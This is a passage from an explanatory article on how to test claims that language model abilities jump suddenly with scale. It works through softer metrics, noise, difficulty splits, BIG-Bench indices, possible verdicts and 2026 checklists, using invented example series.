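| 3. Check the resolution and the confidence intervals | Small tests can hide early progress or produce a jump by luck | Established practice |
| 4. Compute the jump that the metric alone would produce | A smooth softer score may still explain only part of the rise | Proposed in 2026; comparing the sizes of the two jumps is synthesis |
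| 5. Look for a bend in the softer score | A bend means that the models began to improve faster | Established practice; the numerical cutoff is synthesis |
| 6. Add intermediate models and random seeds | One run per size can show a leap where the odds of success changed gradually | Established for small models, rare for large ones |
| 7. Split the items by difficulty | Opposing trends can cancel out and then appear as a jump | Established in research, but not routine |
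| 8. Check that the softer score predicts passing on held-out models | A softer score unrelated to passing can't explain a jump in passing | Established in forecasting; requiring it before a verdict is synthesis |

### Fixing the claim and rescoring the outputs

A claim can be tested if it specifies the models, the items, the horizontal axis and the size of rise that counts as a jump. A developer might define a jump as a rise at least three times the average of the earlier steps. A's last step qualifies on exact match, where it is 45 points and the earlier steps average 11, but not on per-token accuracy, where it equals the average. B's rise qualifies on both scores. The cutoff of three is arbitrary, which is a good reason to choose it before seeing the results.

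The softer score should measure the same ability as the pass/fail score. On multiple-choice questions, for example, it should reflect the gap between right and wrong options. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* reports that accuracy followed this gap.

Schaeffer and colleagues scored the same GPT-3 outputs with different metrics. A researcher who no longer has the outputs needs to run every model again with the same harness. Otherwise a change in prompt, tools or token budget could cause the difference in the results.

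*ArtifactArena* (2026), a benchmark that runs tournaments between things AI models have built, shows how to separate these causes. To test whether the ranking depended on the original tournament's random seeds, its researchers froze the 21 winning entries and replayed all their matches on the original seeds and on a new set. The harness had changed since the original tournament, so they used the current version for both. Of the 210 pairs of models, 201 kept their order, seven swapped places and two became ties. If the researchers had compared the matches on new seeds with the original results, they couldn't have told whether the seeds or the harness caused any changes.

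### Noise and the jump that the metric alone produces

If the developer in the example used 200 sums, the answers would contain 1,000 tokens. The standard error of per-token accuracy would be about 1.5 points for each of the first three models in B, and about 2.2 points for the difference between two of them. The early rises of 3 points could therefore be noise. The 49-point jump is more than 20 times its standard error, so noise can't explain it.

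These standard errors assume that tokens are independent. If a model that gets one digit of a sum wrong tends to get the others wrong too, 1,000 tokens carry less information than 1,000 separate questions. A simple remedy is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the test results and measures how much the score varies between them. Each sample should be made up of whole answers, so that tokens from the same answer stay together. *ArtifactArena* likewise keeps together the two matches that each pair played on the same seed with the sides swapped.

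The developer computes the jump that the metric alone would produce by extending the softer score's earlier trend and converting the result into a pass rate. In A, the softer score rises by 0.15 per model across the first three models, so the trend gives 0.80 for model 4 and 0.95 for model 5. Raising these to the fifth power gives 33% and 77%, the same as the exact-match scores in the table. In B, the trend gives only 0.44 for model 4, or 1.6% exact match. The metric alone would have added about half a point between models 3 and 4, but the exact-match score rose by 58 points.

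Alpay and Alakkad propose a similar test. A researcher fits a curve to a model's confidence below the threshold, uses it to predict the scale at which confidence will cross the threshold, and compares that with the scale at which the pass/fail score jumped. They say that a failed prediction would count against the claim that their mathematical description fits the behaviour in question, but would not refute their theorem. A failure could therefore mean either that the models changed abruptly or that the researcher chose the wrong continuous score.

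The invented series match p⁵ perfectly only because the table uses that formula, and a measured exact-match score may differ from it. Suppose model 4 in A had scored 60% instead of 33%, with the same per-token accuracy of 0.80. Its errors would then be concentrated in fewer answers. The softer score would still be smooth, but p⁵ would leave 27 points unexplained, so the formula would not account for the jump.

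For the many benchmarks that have no token formula, the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues fit between overall capability and benchmark score is a rough substitute. Suppose earlier results put a benchmark's difficulty at 150 and its slope at 0.2 per index point. If a new model's results on other benchmarks put its capability at 150, up from a previous best of 140, the curve predicts that the top score on this benchmark will rise from 12% to 50%. If the new model actually scores 90%, general progress and the shape of the curve don't explain the other 40 points. This method works only after some models have succeeded on the benchmark. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do.

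The scale of the softer score affects whether a curve looks bent. Per-token accuracy can't exceed 1, so researchers may prefer its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper limit, or the loss, −ln p. In A, the last step is 2.3 times the average of the earlier steps in log-odds and the smallest of the four steps in loss, so it misses the cutoff of three on both scales. B's jump is about 20 times the average earlier step in log-odds, 16 times in accuracy and 10 times in loss. A bend that appears on all three scales is much better evidence of a jump than one that appears only on the scale the researcher happened to plot.

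### More models, more seeds and separate groups of items

Even a clear bend shows only that something changed between models 3 and 4. The developer could train a model halfway between them, with twice the compute of model 3. If its per-token accuracy were 0.65, the jump would become two rises of about 25 points each, still steep but less sudden. If it were 0.42, most of the change would have occurred in the last doubling of compute.

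The new model should differ from its neighbours only in scale. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) contrast temperature, the single number that controls when water freezes, with the "scale" of a language model, which covers a huge collection of interdependent parameters, highly structured training text, or both. If the developer also switched to better text for model 4, an intermediate model trained on the old text wouldn't show where the change began.

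The seed studies found that runs of the same size can fall into separate clusters, so the developer should also do several training runs at each size near the bend. That is too expensive for most large models. Varying the prompt is cheaper, but it only tests whether the result depends on the wording.

*Measured or Real?* (2026) examines when such measurements are reliable enough to compare. In one example, the researchers rank language models on 2,365 four-option science questions. They treat seeds or prompt configurations as repeated measurements and analyse each experimental setting separately. They name a winner only if the evidence favours the same model in every setting. A similar rule would make sense for jumps, because a jump that appears with only one of five prompt wordings could be due to that wording rather than a change in ability.

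Splitting the items into groups can show whether a claimed jump applies to all of them. Suppose half the sums in B require carrying a digit and half don't. From model 3 to model 4, per-token accuracy might rise from 0.70 to 0.92 on the sums without carrying and from 0.12 to 0.88 on the sums with it. The average would still rise from 0.41 to 0.90, but most of the jump would come from the sums with carrying. Alternatively, the two groups might change gradually in opposite directions, as Wu and Lo found on MMLU, and only the curve for the average would bend.

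Difficulty labels should come from outside the results under study, because sorting items by the models' own scores can create opposing trends by chance. Sums, for example, could be sorted by the number of carries. *CurveShift* (2026) compares AI agents from before and after the arrival of reasoning models, using a difficulty scale that doesn't depend on the agents' scores. It separates a general rise in ability from a change concentrated at certain difficulties, and notes that a single capability number, such as a time horizon, can't make this distinction.

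A softer score can explain a jump in the pass rate only if the two are related. To check this, the developer can fit the relation between them on some models and use it to predict the pass rates of others, preferably from another model family. If the predictions are poor, a smooth change in the softer score does little to explain the jump.

Noise pulls the correlation between the two scores towards zero, so the raw correlation isn't enough. Charles Spearman's textbook correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities, where 1 means no noise. If the reliabilities are uncertain, the corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. For example, a measured correlation of 0.45 with both reliabilities estimated at 0.4 gives 1.125. *Measured or Real?* reports such impossible values for measures of how hard training images are,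 and allows the correction only if both reliabilities are clearly above zero.

### BIG-Bench's breakthroughness and linearity

With hundreds of tasks, nobody can inspect every curve. BIG-Bench has two indices for sorting them. Breakthroughness is the benchmark's own name for the emergence score introduced earlier, which divides the total change in score by a typical step, based on the median squared step. Linearity uses the mean instead of the median:

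$$\text{linearity}=\frac{\pm\,(\max_i y_i-\min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\text{mean}\,(y_i-y_{i-1})^2}}$$

The symbols mean the same as in the earlier formula, and y is the list of the models' scores, ordered by model size. One big leap barely affects the median step, so breakthroughness is high when most steps are small and one is large. A big leap raises the mean, which lowers linearity. Five models that improve by equal steps score 4 on both measures.

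| Series and score | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|
| A, exact match | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| A, per-token accuracy | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| B, exact match | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| B, per-token accuracy | 14.6 | 2.4 |

Breakthroughness separates the two series clearly on per-token accuracy. It separates them less clearly on exact match, where the values are 4.8 and 5.9, even though B's score jumps from 1% to 59% in one step and A's rises through 12% and 33%.

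This happens because there are so few models. Five models have four steps between them, so the median squared step is the average of the middle two squared steps. For B's exact match, the middle two steps are 0.4 and 18 points, which gives a typical step of 13 points. If the developer leaves out model 5, three steps remain and the middle one is 0.4 points. B's breakthroughness then rises from 5.9 to 160, although the jump between models 3 and 4 is the same. A's falls from 4.8 to 3.8.

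Linearity is steadier than breakthroughness. For five models whose scores never fall, it ranges from 2 for a single leap to 4 for equal steps. But neither measure identifies the cause of a leap or accounts for how far apart the models are in size.

Chance in training can also change the result. In their seed study, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to count using the same data and settings, then drew one curve per seed across the model sizes. Seed 93 gave the highest breakthroughness, with a sudden rise, while seed 205 gave the highest linearity, with a nearly steady rise. A researcher with only one of these seeds would have classified the task confidently and could easily have been wrong. Breakthroughness is useful for finding tasks worth a closer look, but a high value on a handful of models shouldn't settle a dispute about any one task.

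### Possible verdicts

The eight steps can lead to five verdicts. These categories and the wording they allow are also a synthesis.

| Verdict | Evidence it needs | What one may say |
|---|---|---|
| No jump shown | The rise lies within the noise, or vanishes when all models use the same harness | "These results don't show a jump" |
| Explained by the metric | The softer score rises steadily, its trend reproduces the pass/fail jump, and it predicts passing on held-out models | "The pass rate rose steeply while the measured skill rose steadily" |
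| Explained by the mix of items | The overall score bends, but each difficulty group changes gradually | "The average jumped, but no group of items did" |
| Survives | The softer score bends by more than the noise allows, and the bend remains with other seeds and within at least one difficulty group | "Performance on this task changed abruptly between these models" |
| Undecided | The evidence is missing, or the checks disagree | "The results fit both a gradual and a sudden change" |

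A verdict of "survives" applies only to the tested range. For B, performance changed abruptly between models 3 and 4. This doesn't show that the ability appears at the size of model 4, because the change might have come at any size between the two.

"Undecided" will be a common verdict for leading commercial models, because their developers often release only a few sizes and withhold the probabilities, and nobody outside can train an intermediate model. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026), which studies questions that require combining several pieces of information, is a published example. It reports results consistent with a sudden transition but states that the range of models tested was too limited for a definite conclusion. An undecided verdict is more useful if it names the missing result, such as the score of one model inside the gap.

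Further training runs can also change a verdict. If someone retrains model 3 in B with ten seeds and four of the runs reach 0.90, the abrupt difference between two models becomes a gradual change in the odds of success. The original measurement would still be right, but the claim about how ability depends on size would need revising.

### What a vanished jump leaves unchanged

A's jump disappears on per-token accuracy, and this softer score explains why the pass rate rose so fast. The rise is still real, because a bookkeeper who needs correct totals gets them 33% of the time from model 4 and 77% of the time from model 5.

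Models can also improve in a practical way where the curve looks flat. If a program can check each sum, a user can keep asking until an answer passes. With independent attempts, the average number needed is 1 divided by the exact-match rate. In A that is 190 attempts for model 1, 32 for model 2, 9 for model 3, 3 for model 4 and 1.3 for model 5. The number falls most between models 1 and 2, where the exact-match curve rises by less than 3 points. A user who can easily check answers would notice the improvement long before one who gets a single attempt.

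### Why a surviving jump doesn't prove a new mechanism

B's jump could have a mundane cause. Model 4 might be the first to write its digits in the order the scoring program expects, or its training text might have included the test questions. Either would raise both per-token accuracy and exact match, so rescoring wouldn't reveal it.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell write that in the science of complex systems, emergence means a system has reorganised in a way that allows a new, simpler description that still predicts what the system will do. This definition does not require the change to be abrupt. Their standard example is fluid dynamics, which describes water by properties such as mass and pressure, without tracking every molecule.

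They use the word only when at least one of five conditions holds:

- **Scaling:** adding similar components produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation has a new description.
- **Compression:** the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
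- **Novel bases:** the system finds a small internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- **Generalisation:** abilities that the system gained on one task help it solve different ones.

The conditions mostly concern what happens inside a system, and Krakauer and colleagues think such internal evidence is especially important for trained systems. In physics, complex structure can arise from simple parts that follow simple rules. A language model absorbs structure from complex text, and training adjusts each of its parameters individually. Its behaviour alone therefore can't show that the network has entered a new phase. They compare an abrupt gain to the sudden improvement in an unfinished computer program when someone adds the final loop it needs to work, which they wouldn't call emergent.

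In the program example, the output may be so wrong before the loop is in place that even partial credit is near zero. The jump would then still appear under a softer rubric.

The definition also allows for emergence without a jump in scores. Researchers trained a network called OthelloGPT only on legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues treat this as possible emergence through compression, although nobody had scaled up the model. They remain cautious because later work described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and because there was only weak evidence that the network used it to predict moves.

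Krakauer and colleagues set a stricter standard than Wei and colleagues did in 2022, so a jump that fails it can still be an emergent ability in the 2022 sense. Krakauer and colleagues also admit that there is no theory yet of which tasks a model can learn just by getting larger and which need a qualitative change inside it. Their argument therefore shows only that scores can't establish whether a jump that survives a softer rubric involves a new mechanism.

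They find evidence more persuasive when it pairs a score with an internal measurement. In double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again as networks grow. They don't accept this pattern alone as evidence of emergence, because simple regression can show it too. But they cite work in preparation by Guth and Ménard, in which the peak in test error coincides with a qualitative change in how a network encodes what it has learned. Zhao asks for more in his monograph: experiments that remove and restore the ability, a feature or circuit that predicts it, and a simplified mathematical model that predicts the threshold. For B, that could mean finding the components that carry digits and predicting from their growth that accuracy would jump after model 3.

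### Checklists and preregistration rules from 2026

Several proposals from 2026 overlap with the eight steps, and Zhao's July checklist is the closest. Zhao advises researchers to do five things before claiming emergence: use a continuous score where possible, look at separate difficulty levels, vary the prompts, remove worked examples from them, and search for internal measures that change before the visible jump. A claim becomes stronger as it passes more of these checks. The checklist is easy to apply, but it doesn't require researchers to choose metrics or cutoffs beforehand, so they could still try several continuous scores and report the most convenient one.

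*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, from September, gives an example of advance commitment. Before running the experiments, its author set "kill criteria", results that would count against his claims, and he reports that four were met. For the false-alarm checks described earlier, he blocked the capability in 33 runs by removing the necessary data or changing the network's design. The eight steps contain no such control. For an arithmetic test, a developer could add one by training a model on text without any sums and checking that the procedure doesn't find a jump. The evidence comes from one researcher's preprint on small models.

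*Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology*, a mathematical paper by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), sets the strictest rule. It represents single capabilities as points, tested relations between them as lines, and more complex combinations as filled shapes, then tracks whether separate pieces, loops or holes appear or disappear during training. It counts such a change as a "candidate capability emergence" only if the change passes robustness and null-model tests that the researchers fixed before analysing the data, and if performance also improves on an independent task.

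A null model describes what the results would look like if nothing unusual had happened. Liu and colleagues let researchers choose the null model, the statistic, the cutoff for rejection and any correction for multiple tests in each study. In the arithmetic example, the developer could simulate many series in which per-token accuracy keeps rising at its earlier rate, add realistic noise, and count how often a bend as large as B's appears.

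Liu and colleagues score each capability by its median over several prompts and seeds, which could itself create a jump. Suppose five runs each score either 5% or 90%. If two runs score 90%, the median is 5%, but a third raises it to 90%. Reporting the share of successful runs next to the median would avoid this. They do ask researchers to report continuous scores alongside the geometric results. They have worked through only a small invented example so far, and nobody knows how often real models would pass the rule.

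Their requirement of an independent task would be a useful addition to the eight steps. For B, the developer could choose subtraction or longer sums in advance and test those too. If model 4's scores also jumped on these, leaked test questions would be a less likely explanation. If they jumped only on the original sums, the developer should check the training data before claiming that the model had learned to add.
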